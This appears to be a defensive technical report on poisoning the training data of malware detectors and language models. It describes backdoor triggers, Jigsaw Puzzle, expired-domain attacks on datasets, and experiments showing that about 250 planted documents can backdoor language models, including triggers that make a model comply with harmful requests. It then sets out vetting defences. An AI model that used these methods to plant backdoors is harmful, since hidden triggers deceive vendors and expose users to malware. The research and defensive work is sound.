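A trigger is useless if it breaks the file, so the researchers tried to add the LightGBM trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox. The trigger fitted into 75 of the harmless programs. All 75 still appeared benign, and antivirus products from ESET and Norton didn't change their verdicts on any of them. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger added. If the detector catches 56% of those, an attacker who starts with 100 malicious programs gets about 21 past it. A skilled attacker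 could do better by writing new malware to fit the trigger.

The method also worked on other formats. When 1.5% of the training files were planted PDFs, the detector caught 21% of marked malicious documents on average. Results varied widely when fewer files were planted, probably because the dataset had only 10,000 files. When 2% of the training files were planted Android apps, the detector caught 43% of marked malware.

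All the attackers in these experiments knew which features the detector used. This is easy to find out when a detector is built on EMBER's public feature list. A vendor with its own features would be a harder target, although most detectors of this kind draw on the same basic structure of a Windows program.

### A backdoor for one malware family

These triggers protect any malware that carries them, but malware authors gain little from protecting other people's work. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware. Its trigger works in combination with features that the attacker's samples already have in common.

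To find such a trigger, the attacker trains a detector locally and adjusts the trigger over up to 200 rounds. The adjustment favours short triggers that make the attacker's malware look benign, as long as the detector still catches other malware with the same trigger and still accepts harmless apps. The attacker then plants correctly labelled harmless apps that contain the finished trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested this attack on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. The planted apps made up 0.1% of the training set, or roughly 100 apps, and the attack was repeated to protect each of ten malware families. With the trigger added, between 74% and 98% of the protected family's malware passed as benign, compared with 9% to 66% of other malware. The F1 score on ordinary apps stayed within 0.003 of the clean detector's 0.926.

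Training the detector on malware from the same family gave little protection against the attack. In one test on three families, the training set contained two-thirds of each family's known samples, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malware, but at least 88% of the malware with the trigger still evaded detection. The researchers also built triggers from pieces of code taken from real apps, which limited them to 2,171 of the detector's 10,000 features. With these triggers, the success rate for the same three families was between 79% and 93%.

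The narrower backdoor was also much harder to detect. The researchers tested for it with MNTD, which trains thousands of small models, half with random backdoors, and learns to tell the two kinds apart from their outputs. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92 for the blended trigger of Severi and colleagues on EMBER and 0.96 for an ordinary backdoor in the Android detector. For Jigsaw Puzzle it was at most 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. Giving MNTD the exact features the attacker could use made no real difference. The difference from the EMBER result may be partly due to the poisoning rate, which was 4% in that test and 0.1% to 0.2% for Jigsaw Puzzle.

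The attack protects a malware family selectively only if that family differs enough from other malware. The Cussul family didn't, and two-thirds of other malware carrying its trigger also evaded detection. The triggers contained 17 to 47 features. An average app has about 50, so the largest trigger would nearly double its total, though Yang and colleagues think triggers of this size wouldn't stand out. They split the apps at random instead of by date to keep concept drift out of the results, so the experiment doesn't show how long such a backdoor would last.

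### How many files an attacker would have to upload

Shapira, Berend and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried to hide one malicious file at a time. They took harmless programs that resembled the target file, added the same fixed trigger to those programs and the target, and retrained the detector. The trigger required no knowledge of the detector. They repeated this for 23,400 malicious files from 234 families in EMBER.

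The attack needed far more planted samples than the backdoors described above. On average, LightGBM's detection rate for the marked file fell to 50% when planted samples made up 4.1% of the training set, and to zero when they made up 8.7%. For a neural network, the figures were 3.7% and 7.5%. Accuracy on ordinary test files dropped by less than one percentage point in either case. The researchers also tested several real copies of the WannaCry ransomware, and the detectors missed the marked copies when 8% of the training set was poisoned.

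The comparison attack, which hid a whole family, was easier to notice. A poisoning rate of 1% cut LightGBM's detection of the chosen family from 95% to 47%, but it also reduced accuracy on the whole test set from 98% to 95%, and few vendors would release a detector after such a drop.

In a training set of 600,000 files, 8.7% is 52,200 files. Severi and colleagues reduced detection to 56% with 6,000 planted samples, about a quarter of the number Shapira and colleagues needed to reduce it to 50%. The difference is probably due to how much effort went into choosing the trigger. Shapira's team reports that its attack does 16% better under realistic conditions at a poisoning rate of 4%, but the team seems to be comparing it with the weakest attacker in the earlier experiments.

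An attack on a commercial detector would take many more files. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success would require uploading a few million. That is consistent with a training set of tens of millions, since 7.5% of 40 million is 3 million. The estimate may be too low, because an attacker can't choose which uploads a vendor trains on. If the vendor picked its training files at random from one year's VirusTotal feed of 235 million, the attacker would have to add about 19 million files to the feed to reach 7.5%.

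The researchers suggest that an attacker could reach such numbers by uploading from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, or by hiding the trigger in a contribution to a popular code library, so that other people's programs carry it. They regard this as work for a large company or a state. Using a library resembles the Event-Stream case and would need far fewer uploads by the attacker, but the attack was weaker when the researchers planted randomly chosen programs instead of ones that resembled the target.

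An attacker who sends out a thousand marked files may be satisfied if half of them evade detection, and the EMBER results suggest that planting 1% or 2% of the training set can be enough for that. But in a training set of 40 million files, the attacker would have to plant 400,000 to reach even 1%.

### Datasets that change after publication

An attacker can also alter data that others have already collected and checked. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Anyone training a model on such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, often years later.

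Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that whoever buys an expired domain name can put different pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same, so the download looks normal. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control over some 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of the roughly 400 million listed in LAION-400M. Older lists are more exposed. Expired domains accounted for 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, from 2021. Even the brand-new COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total, because its creators had taken nearly a year to build it.

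The researchers tested whether anyone still downloads these lists by buying six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recording the requests, without supplying any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the picture they had chosen in 60% of attempts. That model learns to match pictures with captions, so the result doesn't show how few planted samples it would take to compromise a malware detector.

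Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but people who train language models use complete copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one just before it is copied. The false text then stays in the copy after volunteers have corrected the live page.

Malware collections are better protected against this kind of change. EMBER2024 identifies each file by its hash, so a vendor that checks the hash would detect a replacement. Six of the image datasets have also adopted such checks since Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. A list of phishing pages that stores only addresses is as exposed as a list of images, because a page's owner can change the page at any time. Hashes also don't protect a file's label. If a vendor takes an old list of hashes and fetches new verdicts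 from VirusTotal, it gets whatever the engines report that day, so an attacker who has influenced those verdicts has changed the training set without altering any files.

The same kind of attack may threaten coding agents, AI systems that write software. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets used in post-training, the later stage of a language model's training, can lead these agents to run an attacker's code.

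### How often attackers poison training data

Some real attempts have been reported, mostly second-hand. According to Pittman (2022), spammers poisoned Gmail's spam filter in 2018, which let some malicious messages reach people's inboxes. Email services commonly learn from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, so a spammer with many accounts can supply false labels as well as messages. The ransomware variants that McAfee's researchers traced on VirusTotal, and the altered files that several antivirus companies complained about, also put misleading labels or junk into shared data. None of these reports describes a backdoor with a trigger.

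Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for images that had changed on domains that had also changed owners. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, the only real match came from a domain dealer who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but more than 180 million of its images had changed since publication, and they could examine only a few thousand of the domains closely.

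Their search covered just two datasets. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, finding no attack in two randomly chosen datasets, even with a perfect search, only shows that the share of poisoned datasets is probably below

*1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 78%*

The search also took place in 2022 and 2023 and did not include malware feeds. Its results are a good reason to doubt that this attack was routine at the time, but they support little beyond that.

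Companies worry about poisoning. Severi and colleagues call it one of the most relevant threats to machine-learning models in use, citing a 2020 study of industry views by Kumar and colleagues. Such a study can show how worried companies are but not how often attacks happen, and companies may worry most about attacks they have no good way of detecting.

The best reason to think poisoning is rare is that evasion takes less effort. Dolejš and colleagues got 51% of their malware past a stand-in detector by altering the files, and Košťál and Jureček's altered malware evaded a standard EMBER detector more than 90% of the time. The realistic backdoor on EMBER, by comparison, would let through about 21 of 100 malicious programs, and only after the attacker had planted 6,000 files and waited for someone to train on them. Labelling rules make the wait longer, since EMBER2024 doesn't count a file as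 benign until at least 30 days after its submission. The attacker may also be unable to tell whether the planted samples reached a training set until a detector blocks or misses the first marked malware.

Poisoning could still pay for someone who releases a lot of malware. Suppose it costs *P*, works with probability *q*, and saves the cost *e* of making each program evade the detector some other way. It is then worth the trouble if the number of programs exceeds

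*P ÷ (q · e)*

Suppose poisoning takes as much effort as 200 evasions and has a one in four chance of working. The attacker must then release more than 800 programs while the backdoor lasts for it to be worth planting. Evasion probably gets harder as vendors retrain on evasive malware, which makes a backdoor more attractive to anyone who can plant one.

The shortage of confirmed backdoors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a vendor could have one without recognising it. The vendor has no clean copy of its detector to compare with the poisoned one, and ordinary tests give normal results. The first sign would be marked malware on a customer's computer, which would look like any other missed detection. Analysts would label the file as malware and add it to the training set, and the next retraining might weaken the backdoor without anyone having discovered it.

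Some malware authors have begun to target automated analysis. The misleading text in the samples that Talos collected in 2025 and 2026 was probably meant only to get files past inspection, but it could also poison the training data of a vendor that uses AI to label files.

Poisoning a commercial detector is probably not worthwhile for most criminals at present. They need new malware to work within the week, and they can find out within minutes whether an attempt at evasion has succeeded. A backdoor makes more sense for a patient attacker whose malware stays in use for years, such as an intelligence service. That attacker would also have the strongest reasons to choose a narrow, hidden trigger like Jigsaw Puzzle's.

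## Whether more data dilutes planted samples

Shapira and colleagues estimated that complete success against a commercial detector would take a few million uploads, assuming that an attacker has to plant a certain share of the training set. If that assumption is right, a vendor can protect itself partly by collecting more data, since every clean file reduces the attacker's share. But each new feed or dataset gives attackers another place to plant files. Recent experiments on language models also suggest that a backdoor depends much more on the number of planted samples than on their share.

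### More data from the same feed

If 1,500 of the 600,000 files in a vendor's training set are planted, the poisoning rate is 0.25%. Adding 5.4 million clean files lowers the rate to 0.025%, but only because the new files are cleaner than the old ones. If the vendor instead draws ten times as many files at random from the same feed, it gets ten times as many planted samples, and the rate stays at 0.25%.

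If attackers need a fixed number of planted samples instead of a fixed share, a larger draw makes their work easier. They have to upload about

*planted samples needed × files in the feed ÷ files in the training set*

Suppose attackers need 250 planted files in a vendor's training set. If the vendor picks 600,000 files at random from a year's VirusTotal feed of 235 million, it picks about one file in 390, so the attackers have to upload about 98,000. If the vendor trains on 40 million files from the same feed, about 1,500 uploads are enough.

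### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how many planted samples would defeat every possible defence. They proposed that the answer depends on how much clean data the task requires. If the most efficient learner possible needs at least *n* clean samples to classify a file correctly, then any defence for a training set of *N* samples can tolerate at most on the order of

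*N ÷ n*

planted ones. "On the order of" leaves out a constant factor that nobody knows for malware, so a result of 100 could mean 20 or 500.

Intuitively, a learner has to rely on at least *n* of its samples. If one sample in *n* is planted, a random draw of *n* contains one planted sample on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, or about 37%. Harder tasks need larger draws, which are more likely to include a planted sample if the planted fraction stays the same.

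The formal version of the conjecture concerns a single file. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner can classify that file correctly with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that an attacker who changes about 1/*n* of the training set can reduce any learner's chance of classifying the file correctly to that of a random guess, which is one-half when the choice is between malicious and benign. This attacker knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove samples.

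Because the conjecture applies file by file, the same training set can tolerate many planted samples for one file and few for another. A new copy of Allaple, the old family that filled the 2015 feed, is easy to recognise after a few examples, so *n* is small and the tolerance is high. For a family that accounts for one file in 50,000, even a perfect learner has to see an example, which takes about 50,000 files. In a training set of a million, the tolerance for that family is about 20 planted samples, roughly the number of genuine examples in the set.

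Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in three simplified settings:

- The learner already knows which samples belong together and only has to match *k* groups to *k* labels. It needs on the order of *k* samples, and an attacker needs a share of about 1/*k*.
- The learner has to memorise the labels of *m* unrelated inputs one by one. It needs on the order of *m* samples, and an attacker needs a share of about 1/*m*.
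- Each of *k* classes forms a round cloud of points with the same spread. The learner needs at least on the order of *k*/Δ samples, and an attacker needs a share of about Δ/*k*. Here Δ is close to zero when the file lies almost as near to another class's centre as to its own.

They also made a more general argument about two possible populations of files that require opposite verdicts on the file in question but differ in only a share δ of their samples. A learner needs at least about 1/δ samples to distinguish them, because a smaller draw will probably contain none of the samples that differ. An attacker can make one population look like the other by changing δ*N* samples, which is about *N*/*n* if *n* is about 1/δ.

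This argument isn't a general proof, because *n* can be much larger than 1/δ. For example, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes thousands of tosses, although 1/δ is only 100. When labels are noisy, as malware labels are, an attacker may therefore need many more planted samples than *N*/*n*.

According to Wang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a defence is possible when the number of planted samples grows more slowly than the training set, so that their share approaches zero. That result doesn't specify how small the share must be for a given task. Under the conjecture, the limit is about 1/*n*.

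*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to the conjecture. First, the conjecture covers an attacker who can delete samples and who targets one known file, so it can be too pessimistic about an attacker who can only add samples and wants to raise a model's overall error. Second, *n* is usually unknown.

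In their own experiments, the damage depended heavily on the data. They used the best attacks then known to create planted samples amounting to 3% of the clean data, then trained a linear classifier on both. The error rate rose by less than four percentage points for telling handwritten sixes from nines, but by more than 30 points on the Enron emails. Tasks were more robust when the two classes were far apart and varied little, and when the attacker had little freedom in what a planted sample could look like. For example, a malware feature such as file size can take extreme values, which gives an attacker more freedom than a permission that an app either has or lacks.

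### When outside data exceeds the tolerance

A vendor might have 100,000 trusted files with no planted samples and be considering adding 900,000 outside files. Under the conjecture, if *n* is 10,000 and the unknown constant is ignored, the combined set of a million files tolerates about 100 planted samples. If 0.05% of the outside files are planted, the set contains 450 planted samples, which is far too many. A rate of 0.005% would bring the number down to 45, within the tolerance.

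To derive the general condition, let *T* be the number of trusted files, *U* the number of outside files and *q* the planted share of the outside files. The planted samples stay within the tolerance if

*qU ≤ (T + U) ÷ n*

Dividing both sides by *U* gives

*q ≤ (1 ÷ n) × (1 + T ÷ U)*

In the example, the limit on *q* is about 0.011%. As the vendor adds more outside data, *T*/*U* shrinks and the limit approaches 1/*n*, or 0.01%.

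Each additional outside file raises the tolerance by 1/*n* and the expected number of planted samples by *q*. If *q* is below 1/*n*, the vendor can add any amount of outside data without exceeding the tolerance, and its safety margin grows. If *q* is above 1/*n*, the trusted files can compensate for only a limited amount, up to

*U = T ÷ (nq − 1)*

At a planted share of 0.05%, that is 25,000 files:

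| Outside files added to 100,000 trusted ones | Planted samples tolerated | Planted samples present at 0.005% | Planted samples present at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 900,000 | 100 | 45 | 450 |
| 9,900,000 | 1,000 | 495 | 4,950 |

A detector may be unsafe even when the number of planted samples is within the tolerance. The conjecture gives an upper limit for the best possible defence, and an ordinary training program may fail with far fewer planted samples. Wang and colleagues argue that partition voting, in which many detectors trained on separate parts of the data vote on each file, can come within a constant factor of the limit.

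The calculation also treats all files alike, although the vendor knows which ones it trusts. With 100,000 trusted files and an *n* of 10,000, it already has ten times the data it needs and could do without the outside files. It needs outside data for harder cases, where planted samples can also do the most damage. One such case is the family that makes up one file in 50,000. The trusted set has about two examples of that family, while the combined set has about 20 if the outside files contain it at the same rate. The tolerance for that family is also only about 20, so even the 45 planted samples in the cleaner feed would be too many if the attacker aimed them all at it.

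A vendor would also struggle to show that *q* is low enough. By the rule of three, it would have to check 30,000 randomly chosen outside files and find no planted samples to support a claim that *q* is below 0.01%. That assumes its analysts would recognise a planted sample, which they might not if it were harmless and correctly labelled.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) directly tested whether clean data dilutes a backdoor. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They trained larger models on proportionally more text, as is usual, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half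 and double the usual amount.

The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random in the training text and trained each combination three times. Each planted document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

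The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, increasing perplexity by more than 200, but it didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 20 times smaller. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution. But the results were also similar when only the amount of training text changed and the model size stayed the same.

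They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples were needed. The formula they fitted to these results implies that 80% success takes about 30 planted examples among 1,000 clean ones and about 34 among 100,000. They caution that other formulas may fit as well, so the small difference is more informative than the exact figures.

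Training settings mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In an experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attack needed 20 planted examples to reach 80% success. It needed 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to a sixteenth of its original value. A vendor that used the figure of 250 in its own risk assessment could therefore be badly wrong, even for a language model.

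Clean data had a stronger effect when it came after the planted data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In the Llama experiments, when all the planted examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. A vendor that updates a neural network on clean recent files may therefore gradually remove an old backdoor, but retraining from scratch on its whole archive would mix the planted samples in with everything else again.

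### Tests and objections in 2026

Later work mostly supports the view that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number required varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of planted examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, and that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. They varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

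Later clean training may not remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that behaviour planted in 0.1% of a model's initial training data could survive the clean training that followed.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against overgeneralising from the 250-document result, because the planted behaviour, producing gibberish, is much simpler than secretly sending out a user's data, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the most advanced ones. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more planted data. The 750 examples in *SilentCall* are consistent with it needing more, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

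Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on images of handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that they had marked with a white patch and labelled as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of those four digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

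The researchers' explanation is that, in the planted images alone, the label 7 could go with either the patch or the digits themselves. Unmarked images of the same digits show that it goes with the patch. The effect still required a minimum number of planted examples, and unrelated clean data weakened it in the researchers' language-model tests. A malware training set normally contains many unmarked files of each common kind, so adding more would probably not cause such a jump. The effect may matter more for a rare malware family that a vendor knows mainly from planted samples.

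### Why the number can matter more than the share

The conjecture is about the most that any defence could achieve, whereas Souly and colleagues tested ordinary training with no defence. The conjectured tolerance of *N*/*n* can therefore grow with the training set even though the number of documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant in their 250-document experiment. A good defence could use the additional clean data, but ordinary training doesn't benefit from it because clean data contains almost no information about a rare trigger.

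The simple detector from the discussion of backdoors makes this concrete. Only training files that contain a trigger affect its weight, so adding clean files without the trigger changes nothing. Suppose an attacker plants 250 correctly labelled harmless files with the trigger, and the two classes are equally large. The table compares a trigger that no clean file contains with one that appears by chance in one clean file in 10,000 of each class:

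| Clean files in each class | Weight of a trigger found in no clean file | Weight of a trigger found in 1 clean file in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | −5.5 | −2.2 |
| 3 million | −5.5 | −0.6 |
| 30 million | −5.5 | −0.1 |

A hundred times as much clean data has no effect on the first trigger but makes the second almost ineffective. More data therefore protects against triggers that ordinary malware also contains, but an attacker can avoid this protection by choosing an unusual combination.

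The result of Gao and colleagues is also consistent with this. If 250 planted samples remain enough to create a backdoor however large the training set grows, their share of the data approaches zero, and a defence is then possible in principle. But the vendor has to use one, because collecting more data and training as before would leave the backdoor in place.

Dilution may still force an attacker to use a more conspicuous trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a classifier simple enough to solve exactly, in which the planted samples carry false labels. If π is the poisoning rate, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as

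*π^(−1/2)* for a linear classifier, and *π^(−1/4)* for one that learns its own features

If the vendor dilutes the planted samples a hundredfold, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier but only about three times as strong against the other classifier. Seddik and Seddik saw the same difference in experiments on image datasets. At low poisoning rates, the change in accuracy on clean data is proportional to the square of the rate, so a tenfold dilution makes that change about a hundred times smaller and the backdoor harder to notice in an accuracy test.

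Dilution works better against an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the training text of language models with corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law,

*damage = C · ε^a*

where ε is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its training. In a simple theory, *a* is 2, so a tenfold dilution reduces the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues explain them with a theory in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. Under some conditions that theory gives an exponent of 0.5, and a tenfold dilution then reduces the damage only about threefold. Either way, the share determines the damage, so clean data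 helps.

A vendor that judges a detector's safety by its overall accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that a larger training set protects it against backdoors. The detector would become more resistant to broad damage and its test results would improve, but a backdoor would work as well as before.

### What nobody knows about malware detectors

The malware experiments described so far don't settle whether the number of planted samples or their share of the training set matters. Severi and colleagues varied the number of planted samples in a training set of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies a detector that classifies messages to a language model as harmless or as prompt injection. The study has the same limitation because it adds planted examples while keeping the clean ones constant.

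The difference between needing a fixed share and a fixed number of planted samples is large at commercial scale. In the EMBER experiments, an attacker who could change any feature created a strong backdoor in LightGBM with 1,500 planted samples, or 0.25% of the training set. On a training set of 40 million files, the same attack would take 100,000 planted samples if it depends on the share, but still about 1,500 if it depends on the number.

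Decision trees may behave differently from language models. LightGBM's trees have room for a limited number of questions, and it picks the ones that reduce its errors most. In a small training set, a question that isolates 1,500 planted files may be among the most useful. In a set a hundred times as large, it would compete with questions that correct many thousands of errors. Clean data could then keep the detector from learning the trigger, at least until engineers added trees to use the extra data. The simple detector has no such limit, which is one reason not to apply its table directly to LightGBM.

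Neural networks for malware detection are also hard to predict. The one that Severi and colleagues attacked sometimes caught more marked malware when they planted more files, which wouldn't happen if the attack simply needed a fixed number or a fixed share of planted files. The planted text in the language-model experiments showed the model the behaviour the attacker wanted, whereas in a clean-label attack, a malware detector has to learn to associate the trigger with goodware and then apply that association to malware it has never seen with the trigger. This may take more samples, and the number may depend more on what else is in the training set.

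A vendor can test in isolation whether more clean data protects its own detector. Engineers would add the same number of marked harmless files to an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the clean data, train a detector on each set and count how many marked malware samples each one misses. If the count stays constant as the clean data grows, dilution isn't protecting the detector. They should repeat each run several times because, in the *SilentCall* experiments, the outcome near the threshold depended on the random starting point.

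### Synthetic examples multiply planted ones

When engineers have only a handful of examples of a new attack, they can use a program or a language model to produce many variants of each one. This helps a detector recognise the attack in other forms, but it also multiplies any planted sample among the originals.

Suppose a training set gains 500 variants of each of 20 examples, one of which was planted. Of the 10,000 new examples, 500 derive from the planted one, so the planted share remains 5%. But in a training set of a million, the attacker's share has grown from one in a million to 500 in a million (0.05%), and the attacker had to get only one file accepted. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can exploit this kind of expansion in systems that update a detector with newly discovered attacks on language models.

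The variants don't raise the tolerance to match, because *N* in the conjecture stands for independent samples and near-duplicates add few of those. A planted sample's variants aren't fully independent either, and some may lose the trigger when the program rewrites them. The vendor can't rely on this loss, because a good expansion method should preserve what the examples have in common. It is safer to count originals when estimating how much clean evidence there is, and variants when estimating how strongly one planted sample could affect training.

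## Checking outside data before training

It is much cheaper to keep a planted sample out of a training set than to find it later and train the detector again. A vendor can check each new batch of outside data in seven steps:

| Step | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record provenance | The batch a bad file came in, once someone has found the file | A supplier's false or missing account of a file's origin |
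| 2. Fix and verify the version | Files or labels that someone changed later | Anything planted earlier |
| 3. Quarantine | Broken records, sudden floods, labels that engines soon correct | Correctly labelled planted samples that arrive slowly |
| 4. Compare with a trusted set | Malware labelled benign, unfamiliar files | Planted samples that resemble trusted goodware |
| 5. Filter | Groups of files that share rare values | Triggers made of common values |
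| 6. Train a trial detector | Broad damage, wrong labels in bulk | A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test files |
| 7. Approve or reverse the batch | Nothing new, but reversal limits how long the damage lasts | Attacks that nobody notices |

### Recording provenance

For each file, the vendor should record the source, the arrival date, the hash, the engine verdicts with their dates, the labelling rule and every training run that used the file. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can change the history unnoticed. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

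GitHub, the code-hosting company, depends on such records. Its Dependabot tool monitors more than 30 million software projects and warns them about vulnerable or malicious packages of reusable code. In Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else’s database* (2026), the head of the Dependabot team describes how GitHub used community reports to extend its malware warnings from one package collection to eight. The article recommends linking every record to the exact change at the source that produced it. If a report is wrong, the team can then within minutes reverse everything that arrived with it. GitHub uses the reports to issue warnings and doesn't train a detector on them, so its experience is relevant to handling shared data but offers little evidence about backdoors.

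A company that both uses a shared collection and contributes to it will eventually receive its own findings back under someone else's name, and they will look like independent confirmation. The article's remedy is to fingerprint every report before sharing it and drop incoming records that match. An antivirus vendor has the same problem when its own engine is one of those that flagged a file on VirusTotal. The vendor can easily subtract its own flag, but a fingerprint won't show which other engines copied that flag.

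Reconciling data formats took most of GitHub's engineering effort on the project. Some package registries treat names as case-sensitive and others don't, and some reports list exact versions while others give ranges. A conversion mistake causes no visible failure, but the system then warns the wrong people or fails to warn the right ones. The article advises setting malformed records aside and telling the source, even if the software could probably infer the intended value.

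Malware datasets are inconsistent in similar ways. The original EMBER and EMBER2024 use different feature lists, so a vendor can't simply merge them. Dolejš and colleagues combined EMBER2024 with a collection of original files by computing the newer features for those files. They also set values such as timestamps and checksums to zero, presumably to keep a detector from using them to tell the collections apart.

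### Fixing and verifying the version

The vendor then saves a fixed copy of the batch. Under the NSA guidance, publishers should attach a hash to each item, and users should discard any download that doesn't match its hash. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. The vendor should also check the database's certificate at the start of every training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the database.

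These checks detect files that an outsider replaced after publication or an employee changed in storage. They don't help if an attacker planted a file before the publisher computed its hash, because the hash will match. The vendor should also save and sign the engine verdicts, since a label fetched next month may be different.

Data crawled from the web have no original version to compare with, so the guidance suggests trusting only content that appears on many sites. This is like counting how many antivirus engines flag a file, and it has the same weakness, because websites copy from one another.

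### Holding new data in quarantine

Engineers can study new data in quarantine, but the training program can't use it. Waiting gives antivirus engines time to correct early mistakes and hinders attackers who count on quick updates. NIST notes that in the real poisoning incidents it describes, attackers made their samples after a model's first release, expecting it to keep learning. The fastest case was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

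Automatic checks can compare the size and make-up of the batch with those of an ordinary day. They would probably have flagged the flood of near-identical ransomware files that McAfee's researchers traced on VirusTotal. The vendor can also remove near-duplicates. Dolejš and colleagues used TLSH, which gives similar files similar fingerprints. Matching these fingerprints could reduce many slightly different copies of one planted app to a single file, but it won't connect 6,000 different programs that share only a trigger.

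GitHub publishes its malware warnings without having a person read each one, although it handles only tens of records a day. Its team argues that reviewers couldn't keep up and that limiting the damage works better. A cap on the number of warnings from a single import stops a corrupted batch from flooding users before someone notices. A vendor could similarly cap the number of training files from each uploader. But with a cap of 500, an attacker could still plant 6,000 files by using 12 accounts, which takes little extra effort.

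Quarantine delays the detector's training on new malware. A vendor can shorten the delay by releasing malware from quarantine sooner than goodware, since the backdoors described so far all depend on files labelled benign.

### Comparing new data with a trusted set

A trusted set contains files that the vendor has checked itself or collected from sources that attackers can't easily reach. The vendor can train small models on these files and check whether their predictions match the labels of the new ones.

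Dolejš and colleagues tested this kind of filter in their study of continuous malware ingestion. They trained three LightGBM models on data kept separate from the incoming feed. One model used the distribution of bytes in a file, another used its text and imported libraries, and the third used its structure. A new file entered the training set only if all three models agreed on it.

The filter caught up to 95.6% of the planted samples, which were malware altered to look benign. At that rate, it would miss 264 of 6,000 planted samples. In language models, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, but nobody knows how many samples it would take in a malware detector.

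The filter also rejected 15.5% of the clean data. In a batch of 600,000 files with 6,000 planted samples, it would reject about 92,000 clean files, which analysts would have to check or the vendor would have to discard. At the pace of two and a quarter minutes per file that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues measured, checking them would take one analyst nearly two years.

The figure of 95.6% is for the most heavily altered malware, with eight additions of each kind. The structural model alone caught 94.2% of it, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. Lighter alterations, which added two entries to the list of imported functions, lowered recall the most. The study also didn't include harmless programs with a trigger. A filter that looks for malware among files labelled benign would probably not reject those.

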